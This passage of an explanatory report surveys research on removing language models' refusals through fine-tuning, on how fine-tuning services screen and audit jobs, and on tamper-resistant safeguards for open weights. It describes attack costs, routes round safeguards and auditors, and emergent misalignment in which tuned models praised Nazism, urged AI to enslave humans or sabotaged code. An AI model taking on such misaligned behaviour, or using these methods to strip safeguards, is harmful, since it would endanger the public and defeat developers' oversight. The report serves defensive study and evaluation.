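That range is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that only counted words scored about 84%. Versions of the models without safety training also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones nearly as well as the safety-trained versions. That ability therefore seems to come mainly from pre-training. Safety training connects it to a refusal, and fine-tuning breaks the connection. The connection also has no single fixed location that a developer could protect. When Lee and colleagues froze the layers that had seemed responsible, fine-tuning still removed refusals by changing the remaining layers.

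### The first words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced the same fragility to how answers begin. A small Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to a set of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers made the version without safety training start its answers with a short apology, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. That version had already learned from ordinary text in pre-training that an apology usually leads to a refusal.

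A model can therefore do well on safety tests even if training has changed little beyond the opening words of its answers. A word-by-word comparison of Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training found that most of the difference was in those opening words. The researchers think this is partly due to how companies collect training examples. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start by helping and then stop. And when a model is trained on its own answers, it nearly always opens with a refusal, so the training rarely corrects what would follow a different opening.

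When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples, the first few words of its answers changed the most. This matches the invented example above, where the largest push was on the first word. The model answered 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Two later studies suggest that shallow refusals may be a product of common training methods, which developers could change. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal for harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although the signal is hard to detect from the words the model is producing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that, across three models, suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as the standard method, including well into the answer. The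 improved models were better at resisting jailbreaks that supply the opening words of an answer, but this does not show that their refusals would survive further training, since fine-tuning can change later words too.

### What removal has cost

In the best-known early result, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to alter GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, so the company may have tightened its service since.

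In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported an equivalent result with downloaded weights. When Meta released Llama 2-Chat 70B, it belonged to the most capable open-weight family, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. For less than $200, the researchers cut its refusal rate from 95% to under 1%. Its scores on two general tests rose by a percentage point. The researchers did not publish the altered model or their training data.

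A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) put the cost below $2.50 for a model of the same size from the next Llama generation. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the $200 also covered producing the training examples. Still, the paper estimates that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024.

Newer models have not been reliably harder to alter. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, tested 16 models, including closed ones from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. The models' safety scores fell substantially after training on examples that contained nothing harmful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments. They found that success depended heavily on the model and did not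 rise steadily with its size, and that some attacks on older models had little effect on recent ones. Many of these attacks planted hidden triggers instead of removing refusals, so the results are weaker evidence about a thief who only wants a model that complies.

A drop in refusals is also an inexact measure of added harm. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses with two programs, one that detected explicit refusals and one that classified content as safe or unsafe. The two programs' results conflicted for about 11% of the responses, most of which contained no refusal but were still rated safe. Neither program could show whether an unsafe answer would have helped anyone cause harm.

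Removing a model's refusals costs far less than building the model. Nobody outside the companies knows what it would cost to remove the refusals of a frontier model, but suppose it were a thousand times the *Badllama 3* figure. That would be $2,500, or about 0.003% of the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4. Renting enough chips to run the stolen model for any length of time would probably cost more.

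*Token Buncher* (2025) makes a narrower comparison between harmful fine-tuning, which took 1 to 1.83 hours on a single graphics chip, and teaching a pre-trained model to follow instructions. The latter takes 500 to 2,560 such hours, or roughly 270 to 1,400 times as long, not counting pre-training. Lack of skill is more likely than lack of money to make removing refusals difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that many users of open-weight models won't have the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards. A group able to steal weights from a leading company would presumably have both.

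### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning a model to tutor children or answer questions about insurance can weaken its refusals even when nobody intends it to. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of ordinary instructions. The model then answered 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%. For a small Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. These increases are much smaller than those a deliberate attack produced, but a school that bought such a tutor would have little reason to check for them.

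More recent experiments found larger accidental losses. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned several models on 100 harmless examples. Models that had answered almost no harmful requests then answered as many as 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Examples chosen at random, or for low conflict with safety training, did comparable damage. This counts against an existing explanation that blamed a few unusual examples that happen to conflict with safety training.

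The refusal was still partly there. As the altered model processed a harmful request, the internal signal for refusing grew from layer to layer much as before, but a signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Training on a few safety examples brought refusals back. Even starting each answer with a fixed, refusal-like phrase halved the harmful answers without any change to the weights. An honest customer who tests a fine-tuned model can therefore probably repair it with little effort, so the danger is mostly that customers won't test.

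Training on a harmless task can also affect refusals, though the reason is less obvious. If refusal depends on ten directions among 70 billion weights, a random change to the weights would on average put only one part in seven billion of its squared length along them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the changes made by training are not random. Because the gradient changes as the weights move, the curvature of the loss can bend the path toward the sensitive directions even if the first steps avoid them entirely.

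Under the proof's assumptions, the drift into sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, t². The loss of safety grows with the square of the drift, and so with t⁴. Training for twice as long early on would therefore do about sixteen times the damage, which could explain why refusals sometimes seem to vanish suddenly. The proof assumes that the model starts perfectly trained to refuse, and it covers only the early part of fine-tuning.

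The theory also doesn't fit some of the measurements well. According to the theory, refusals depend on sharply curved directions, where a small change to the weights does a lot of damage. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made this curvature about a hundred times smaller in most layers. It rose again only during harmless fine-tuning, mainly near the model's output, where it grew 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science knowledge. The two groups agree that refusal depends on few directions, but they disagree about how sharply curved those directions are before fine-tuning begins.

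### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly without removing its refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), first released in February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a chosen set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or deceptive in ways its developer never intended. The original model gave no such answers. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned the same way, the share was about 50%. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

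The altered models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did so, but did not show the same broad malice. Training on the same flawed code didn't produce that malice either when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The researchers suspect that the malice depends on the intent the examples imply, so a model that learns to sabotage its user's code may also learn to act like a saboteur in other situations.

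Two 2026 studies suggest that the tendency exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions linked to a character the model can take on. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activations from before any narrow training to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers.

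Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also note that the original 20% came from eight questions that the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see the effect.

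The two groups also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the problem. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-weight model during training and concluded that stopping early would not reliably avoid it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, they could have stopped before it began and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. However, they counted a model as safe when its difference from a comparison model was not statistically significant, which could miss a small effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) notes that different judges can produce quite different rates from the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so widely.

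Bad behavior can spread even through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences produced by a misaligned one. The second model could become misaligned too, although the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning on another model's output could therefore introduce problems that no reader of the data would see.

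Emergent misalignment matters much less for weight theft than the loss of refusals does. A thief wants a model that follows instructions, and one that sabotages its user's code is less useful to the thief. Emergent misalignment is more of a worry for honest customers of a fine-tuning service and for the people who use what those customers build.

### The largest closed models

Only Anthropic can try full fine-tuning on Mythos 5, because it hasn't released the weights. Outsiders can alter some closed models through fine-tuning services, but the company controls the method and can screen the data. The January 2026 study by Guo and colleagues shows that closed models can still lose their refusals. But it came out before Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the studies that had full access to weights mostly used much smaller models.

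The largest models could be more difficult to alter, since they get more safety training and companies may already use methods that make refusals harder to remove. Anthropic's helpful-only models don't show how little an outsider would have to spend to produce something similar from the finished model, because Anthropic can make them with its own data and at an earlier stage of training. Still, gradient descent works the same way at any size, so the cost is unlikely to come near that of training a new model.

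A developer could settle much of this by attacking its own model. OpenAI did so before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company disabled some of the safety behavior of the larger gpt-oss model and measured how dangerous the result was. A company could do the same with a closed model, on isolated machines, using a team that had no part in the safety training.

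The most useful result would be a curve showing how many refusals and how much dangerous ability remain after the team spends $100, $10,000 and $1 million on removing refusals. The helpful-only version would show the upper limit for ability. The company could publish the curve without revealing how the team removed the refusals. If refusals held at $1 million, stealing the weights would be much less attractive to everyone except states. A company whose model lost its refusals for $100 could no longer count refusal training as protection after its weights were stolen.

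## Whether a company can police its own fine-tuning service

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can weaken its refusals without stealing its weights. The customer chooses the training data, but the company still holds the weights and can intervene at several points, from when the customer signs up to when the tuned model answers.

### What the customer supplies

In supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, the customer uploads requests paired with the answers they want. Google Cloud suggests hundreds or thousands of pairs for jobs like sorting documents or matching a house style. Google then trains a small set of additional weights and runs them with the original model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. A few dozen prompts may be enough. A company that offers reinforcement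 fine-tuning has to check the scoring rules as well as the prompts.

Training only a few added weights saves computing power, but it can still remove a model's refusals. In a 2023 study, researchers used this method to remove Llama 2-Chat's refusals for less than $200.

Companies generally don't repeat their expensive safety training after a customer fines-tunes a model, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses. They therefore rely on the model still refusing harmful requests afterward. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes one such defense, points out that the company is wholly responsible for safety because it both trains and hosts the altered model.

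### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which featured in much of the early research. Since May 7, 2026, it has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. In July it also shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and their tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to shut down with the original models on January 14. OpenAI gave no reason in its published timeline, so the closure isn't evidence that its checks had failed.

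Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It released several stronger Gemini 4 models the same month without announcing fine-tuning for them. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists OpenAI's o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as open by invitation only. Anthropic's own API had no fine-tuning as of spring 2026, and Anthropic's *Glossary* tells interested customers to ask their contact at the company. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, along with Amazon's own Nova models and several of Meta's Llama models.

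Strict checks on the Llama models would achieve little, since a customer who failed them could download the weights and train them elsewhere. The checks matter for closed models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publicly offer fine-tuning of their strongest ones. For now, someone who beat every check would usually get an older or smaller model without its refusals. The present risk is therefore smaller than the early studies suggest, but it could grow as soon as a company decides to meet demand for tuning a better model. Customers already use fine-tuning heavily. Microsoft reported that hundreds of them had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

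### Checking the customer

Before training starts, a company can check a customer's identity and past use of the service, and turn away anyone it doesn't know. OpenAI's shrinking list and Microsoft's invitations both keep out unknown customers, whether or not that is their purpose. Verification deters casual abuse. It also makes a ban harder to get around, because a banned customer has to find a new identity before trying again.

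Checking customers works less well against someone who uses a real customer's identity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent attempts to misuse AI models involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that companies struggle to detect this without monitoring traffic. An honest firm may also put its tuned model into an app with thousands of users whom the provider has never checked. A Google Cloud feature that became generally available in November lets such firms label each request with an anonymous number for the person behind it. If a firm chooses to use these labels, Google can trace a violation to one user without penalizing the whole firm.

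Strict verification mostly burdens new customers, because a start-up with a good reason to fine-tune a model but no record with the company looks much like an attacker with a new account.

### Screening the examples

Microsoft next checks the training data automatically. If the examples contain harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. This should stop people who upload openly harmful material, and honest customers who have included some without noticing.

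Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, report that screening training data for harmful content is not enough to stop harmful fine-tuning. Screening also doesn't prevent accidents, since a model can stop refusing harmful requests after training on entirely harmless examples.

Some honest customers need data that looks harmful. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organization that was building a classifier and already had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on its deployed models. Microsoft's training check still rejected its data as violent, and the organization couldn't remove the flagged examples because the classifier needed them.

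In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that OpenAI rejected a dataset as unsafe even though its own moderation model had flagged nothing in it and the same data had worked with the older GPT-3.5. Nobody else can see that dataset, so the complaint shows only that customers can find the rejections hard to understand. OpenAI may have said little on purpose, because a detailed explanation would also help an attacker revise a rejected file.

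### Protecting refusals during training

A company can also change the training itself, by adding examples of its own in which the model refuses a harmful request:

total loss = loss on the customer's examples + *k* × loss on the refusal examples

The number *k* sets how much the refusals count. When *k* is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. As *k* rises, a change that damages refusals has to improve performance on the customer's task by more for training to keep it. Another version replaces the second term with a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting point. This protects all of the model's original abilities and behavior, including behavior the customer is paying to change.

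Both methods have the advantage that nobody has to decide which customers are honest. *Surgery* assumes that the company can't separate the harmful examples in a file from the rest, and tries to make training on the mixture safe. The methods are probably best at preventing accidental loss of refusals, where nothing in the customer's data strongly trains the model not to refuse. The earlier finding that a few safety examples restored refusals after harmless fine-tuning also suggests this.

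These defenses are less dependable against someone trying to defeat them. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defenses from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defense built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. Success also depended on the model's design and on how much safety training it had already had. A company therefore can't assume that a defense it tested on an earlier model will protect a new one.

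*SafeTuneBed* judges a defense by whether the fine-tuned model rarely gives harmful answers and keeps normal accuracy on the customer's task. A defense can easily reduce harmful answers by sacrificing that accuracy. With a large enough *k*, for example, a poison-control center's tuned model might still refuse to discuss poisons.

### Testing the tuned model

After training, the company can test the altered model before the customer gets to use it. Microsoft tests each one for harmful responses, and OpenAI runs a refusal test, as a job log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows. Unlike data screening, such a test can catch a model that lost its refusals by accident, because it measures the model's behavior, whatever the cause.

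The tests also go wrong. The customer who posted that log had a model fail because of an internal error in the test, after about 47 minutes of training. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed a test that the first had passed. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had since released a fix.

A model can answer every question in a standard set safely and still behave badly in situations the questions don't cover. Egler and colleagues tried to address this with an auditing agent, a language model that investigates each fine-tuning job. The agent could read the training examples, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and design its own tests based on what it found. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

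The researchers used OpenAI's service to make eight harmful fine-tunes, based on published attacks, and five benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at two limits on false alarms.

| What the auditor could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
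| A standard set of harmful questions | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The examples, both models and adapted tests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits reviewed by a lead auditor, with only the examples and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The best result, 56.2%, is nearly three times what the standard questions achieved alone, but the auditor still missed more than four in ten. Adding tools didn't always help, because an auditor with more ways to probe a model also found more that seemed suspicious in benign ones. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, a few very high scores for benign models were enough to ruin the result for the full set of tools. Combining ten audits worked much better at that limit.

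Some of the false alarms were partly right. A model tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. Even with a better auditor, a company would still have to decide as a matter of policy whether to block that model.

The false-alarm rates are based on only 20 audits of each of five benign models, so a rate of 1% is a single audit. Real services handle a far wider range of honest jobs. The study also covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well an auditor would handle the reinforcement fine-tuning that Microsoft offers on GPT-5. On the other hand, Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and a newer one might investigate better. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

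Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs, of which ten are harmful. At the study's rates, the auditor would catch five or six of the harmful ones and raise about 100 false alarms. If the company automatically rejected every flagged job, about 95% of the rejected customers would be honest. If people reviewed the flagged jobs instead, they would have roughly 106 to check, which seems manageable. With human review, a detector of this quality would be useful even though it isn't accurate enough to act alone.

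Missed jobs are harder to deal with, because an attacker can try again. If the auditor had a 56.2% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it would have about an 18% chance of catching three attempts in a row. A company with an imperfect audit therefore also needs good customer verification, so that an attacker loses the account the first time they are caught and can't easily get another.

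### Watching the answers

Even if a model passes every earlier test, its answers still go through the company's systems, where classifiers and monitoring apply. Egler and colleagues did not study this stage, so a live service that used it could do better than their figures.

How much protection a hosted model keeps after fine-tuning removes its refusals depends on what its classifiers cover. If they cover only a few subjects, as Fable 5's do, all the other subjects would lose most of their protection. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore needs broader filters on tuned models than on its ordinary ones.

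The company also needs to retest its filters after each fine-tune, because fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that a probe may keep working after a model stops refusing, but not equally well in every model.

For honest customers, the main drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy. A bank or hospital may not want an AI company to keep its data, but the slower kinds of monitoring require stored records. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop a compromise in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. It planned to phase this in from late 2026 and, until it was ready, to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic designed the system for its ordinary models, but the conflict would be more serious for a fine-tuning service, because customers often fine-tune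 on their most sensitive data.

### A mistake the company can take back

Defenders of fine-tuning services can fairly argue that no single check has to be perfect, because the company still controls the tuned models. If it discovers that one no longer refuses harmful requests, it can switch that model off, ban the customer and search its other tuned models for the same problem. Where fine-tuning produced only a small set of added weights, the company can delete those and leave the original model untouched. It can then improve its checks before the next attempt. After a theft, the company cannot switch off or delete the stolen copy, even if it learns of the theft the same day.

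Withdrawing a tuned model limits harm that builds up over time. If a group plans to run scams with the model for a year, and the company notices and withdraws it after two weeks, the company prevents most of the damage. Withdrawal does much less to prevent harm that needs only a few good answers, since the company can't take back what the model has already told someone. Many of the worst cases probably fall between the two. If building a biological weapon takes sustained help, as Anthropic believes, the company would have some time to detect the misuse through monitoring.

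All of this depends on the company noticing. A tuned model that nobody monitors can do harm for as long as a stolen one, although the company could still stop it as soon as someone found out. Losing a model's refusals through a fine-tuning service therefore seems clearly less serious than losing its weights, provided the company keeps usable records and somebody reviews them.

### What would show that the checks are enough

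The published numbers are for single defenses, mostly tested in laboratory conditions, while a company would use all of its checks together. If three independent checks each missed 44% of harmful jobs, only about 8.5% would get past all three, but if every check missed the same jobs, 44% would get through. False alarms also add up, because five independent checks that each wrongly stopped 1% of honest jobs would together stop nearly 5%.

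Outside testers could measure this on a live service, with the company's permission. They would open ordinary customer accounts and submit a mixture of harmful and honest jobs, without telling the staff who run the checks which were which. They should measure failure by how often they get seriously harmful answers from a tuned model, not by how often a bad file passes the first screen. They should also record how long the company takes to withdraw each harmful model, and adapt after failed attempts, as real attackers would.

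The test would need many different legitimate jobs, especially awkward ones like Ayala's classifier. If the company blocked none of 300 representative legitimate jobs, the testers could be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below 1%. Auditing five models repeatedly can't support that conclusion. The same arithmetic applies to attacks, so even if 30 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

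Google's service would be a good place to start, since it is generally available on a recent model. The company could publish the detection and false-alarm rates while keeping the attacks private. If testers rarely got harmful answers, and Google withdrew harmful models quickly while blocking few legitimate customers, that would be a strong argument for offering fine-tuning on better models. If testers regularly got harmful answers for days before anyone noticed, the companies that keep their best models out of these services would have good reason to continue.

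## Whether safeguards can survive once someone holds the weights

A company can't withdraw a model once someone else holds the weights, so any lasting protection has to be built into the weights. Researchers have tried three main approaches: training a model so that later tampering fails or ruins it, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and making a tampered model give unreliable answers on dangerous subjects.

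### Rehearsing the attack during training

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, makes simulated attacks part of a model's training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began with a model that they had already trained to do badly on a dangerous subject. Then they repeated a cycle many times. They simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, measured how much of the dangerous ability came back, and adjusted the model's starting weights so that the same attack would recover less. Each adjustment lowered a combined loss:

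total loss = *a* × ability recovered by the simulated attack + *b* × damage to ordinary abilities

The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between the terms. Without the second term, a developer could protect the model very well by filling its weights with noise, but that would make it useless to everyone.

The main experiment used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and tested it on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Guessing would score 25%, and the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. Models with four other defenses scored between 61% and 66% after the attacks.

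TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model.

### When other researchers ran the tests

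An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the later one claims only hundreds. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the original software to run three of the original attacks on the released biology model, five times each, varying only the random element in training. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. In the new runs, every attack raised the score to more than 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score.

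An attacker needs only one successful run. If an attack works a quarter of the time, five attempts have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The TAR paper's headline figure averaged all its attacks, many of them close variants of one another, so the few that broke the defense hardly affected it. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that some kinds of fine-tuning overcame the defense, but a reader who saw only the average would have missed this.

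The results also varied with the training software, small changes to the attack and, for an earlier TAR model, the format of the test questions. More seriously, fine-tuning on unrelated material brought back much of the dangerous knowledge. That material couldn't have taught the model the answers, so TAR must have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Qi and colleagues also found that the protected model had lost more useful ability than the original tests had shown. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that some defenses against fine-tuning also fail against attackers who do no fine-tuning.

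Qi and colleagues accept that defenses like TAR may still make attacks harder for some attackers, and that weaker defenses could stop honest users from removing a safeguard by accident. But a developer who relied on TAR's original results when releasing dangerous weights would have been badly misled.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker who removes its refusals must also teach it the subject, which takes more training and suitable material. Developers can try to keep a model from learning a subject by filtering the text they use in pre-training.

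In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two listed terms associated with risky biology, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A weaker version used a classifier in the last part of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

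The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to the missing subject. That was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had brought the knowledge back in models protected with TAR, but it did not do so in the filtered models, so an honest customer would be unlikely to undo the protection by accident. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

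These models were much weaker than current ones, though, and had not been trained as assistants. The researchers stopped training once the models could reach 50% on the standard biology test, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a highly capable model could infer on its own.

Discarding whole documents also wastes the harmless text around a dangerous passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It could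 still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

Replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods did not add much protection. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on scientific papers they had rewritten to be wrong, which often raised the models' scores on the biology test. They suspect the models picked up enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

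### What a filter can't keep out

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models answered them well. A second safeguard, added after pre-training, stopped models from using such passages, but none of the defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

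How much this matters depends on what information the attacker has. Someone with clear instructions may not need a model to repeat them. But a capable model could combine many technical papers, explain them and correct a beginner's mistakes, so an attacker who has those papers might still gain a great deal. These experiments can't measure that gain because they used small models.

The same weakness could be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses out of the weights and keep it in a database that only trusted users can reach through the model. A vaccine laboratory would then get answers that are unavailable to a thief who took only the weights. The company might not need a second, more knowledgeable model for the laboratory, but it would have to guard the database.

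O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, since earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had not reliably made models safer.

Hacking skill is probably hard to filter out too. A developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but finding a new flaw in a browser depends largely on reading code closely and understanding how programs fail. A model learns both from ordinary programming material, and removing that material would ruin the model for software developers. The filtering experiments covered biology and medicine, so they are little evidence that filtering would work for hacking. TAR's cybersecurity version lowered scores on multiple-choice questions, but that is much easier than preventing a model from building a working attack.

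### Making a tampered model untrustworthy

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that an attacker will remove a model's refusals, and tries to make the answers the attacker gets unreliable. The method simulates the attack during training and rewards the model for fluent answers that contain a critical error. When the simulation is off, training keeps the model's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original. Nothing marks the false answers, so an attacker would have to check every detail before spending time and money on a procedure.

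Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, tested the defense on eight models with 9 billion to 122 billion weights, using chemical and biological requests. A language model judged that, after an attack, between 51% and 90% of the answers from seven of the models contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defense. For the smallest model, the figure was only 20%, which failed the study's own standard.

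The models lost little useful ability. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, though some became slightly worse at giving correct details of harmless laboratory work. Until someone attacked them, they refused about as often as before.

How well the defense survived further training depended on the training material. For a model with 14 billion weights, 3,000 training steps on harmless material cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but the answers mostly became vaguer. The model still got only about 16% of the critical details right, compared with 52% for an attacked model that never had the defense. Training on outside information about dangerous subjects raised the share of critical details it got right to 38%, so an attacker with another source can undo much of the protection.

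An attacker can also compare many answers to the same request. This recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests with the 14-billion-weight model and 62.5% with a 27-billion-weight model. A defense whose effectiveness varies this much between models needs to be tested on each one.

The false answers could also hurt people who aren't attackers, such as someone who downloads a modified copy of a model without knowing its history and trusts what it says. And a wrong procedure can be more dangerous than the right one. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' answers, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich concludes that safe use would require closer supervision of the false answers than the study achieved.

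The defense fails if the attacker can get the version of the model from before the deceptive training, and someone stealing weights from a company's systems might find that version too.

### What a higher cost buys

Supporters of these methods reply that a safeguard can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker may run short of good training material before computing power. The test and documents they used to represent risky biology reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous training material might require rarer expertise, and a lone attacker could be unable to assemble it even if the fine-tuning were easy.

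An EA Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, is much less hopeful. It estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200 in computing, and expects AI agents to do a growing share of the skilled work. It points out that undoing a safeguard can never cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch, and that the cost of training keeps falling. On the post's faster estimate, the effective cost of computing drops 4.2-fold each year. At that rate, a safeguard would have to cost more than $700,000 to undo today to still cost $10,000 to undo in three years. The post concludes that safeguards can, at best, give other defenses more time.

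The two sides are partly describing different attackers. An obstacle that costs $20,000 to overcome might well stop someone working alone with a downloaded model. A group able to steal weights from a leading company could probably pay that and hire the experts. Built-in safeguards may therefore be less effective against the original thief than against the many people who would get the model if the thief leaked it.

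### Whether larger models resist longer

The post's case depends on how quickly the cost of undoing a safeguard rises with the size of the model. It uses a simple formula:

cost for the larger model = cost for the smaller model × (ratio of their sizes)^*k*

When *k* is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to attack. The author knew of no published measurements of *k*, but two papers from autumn 2026 have begun to report them.

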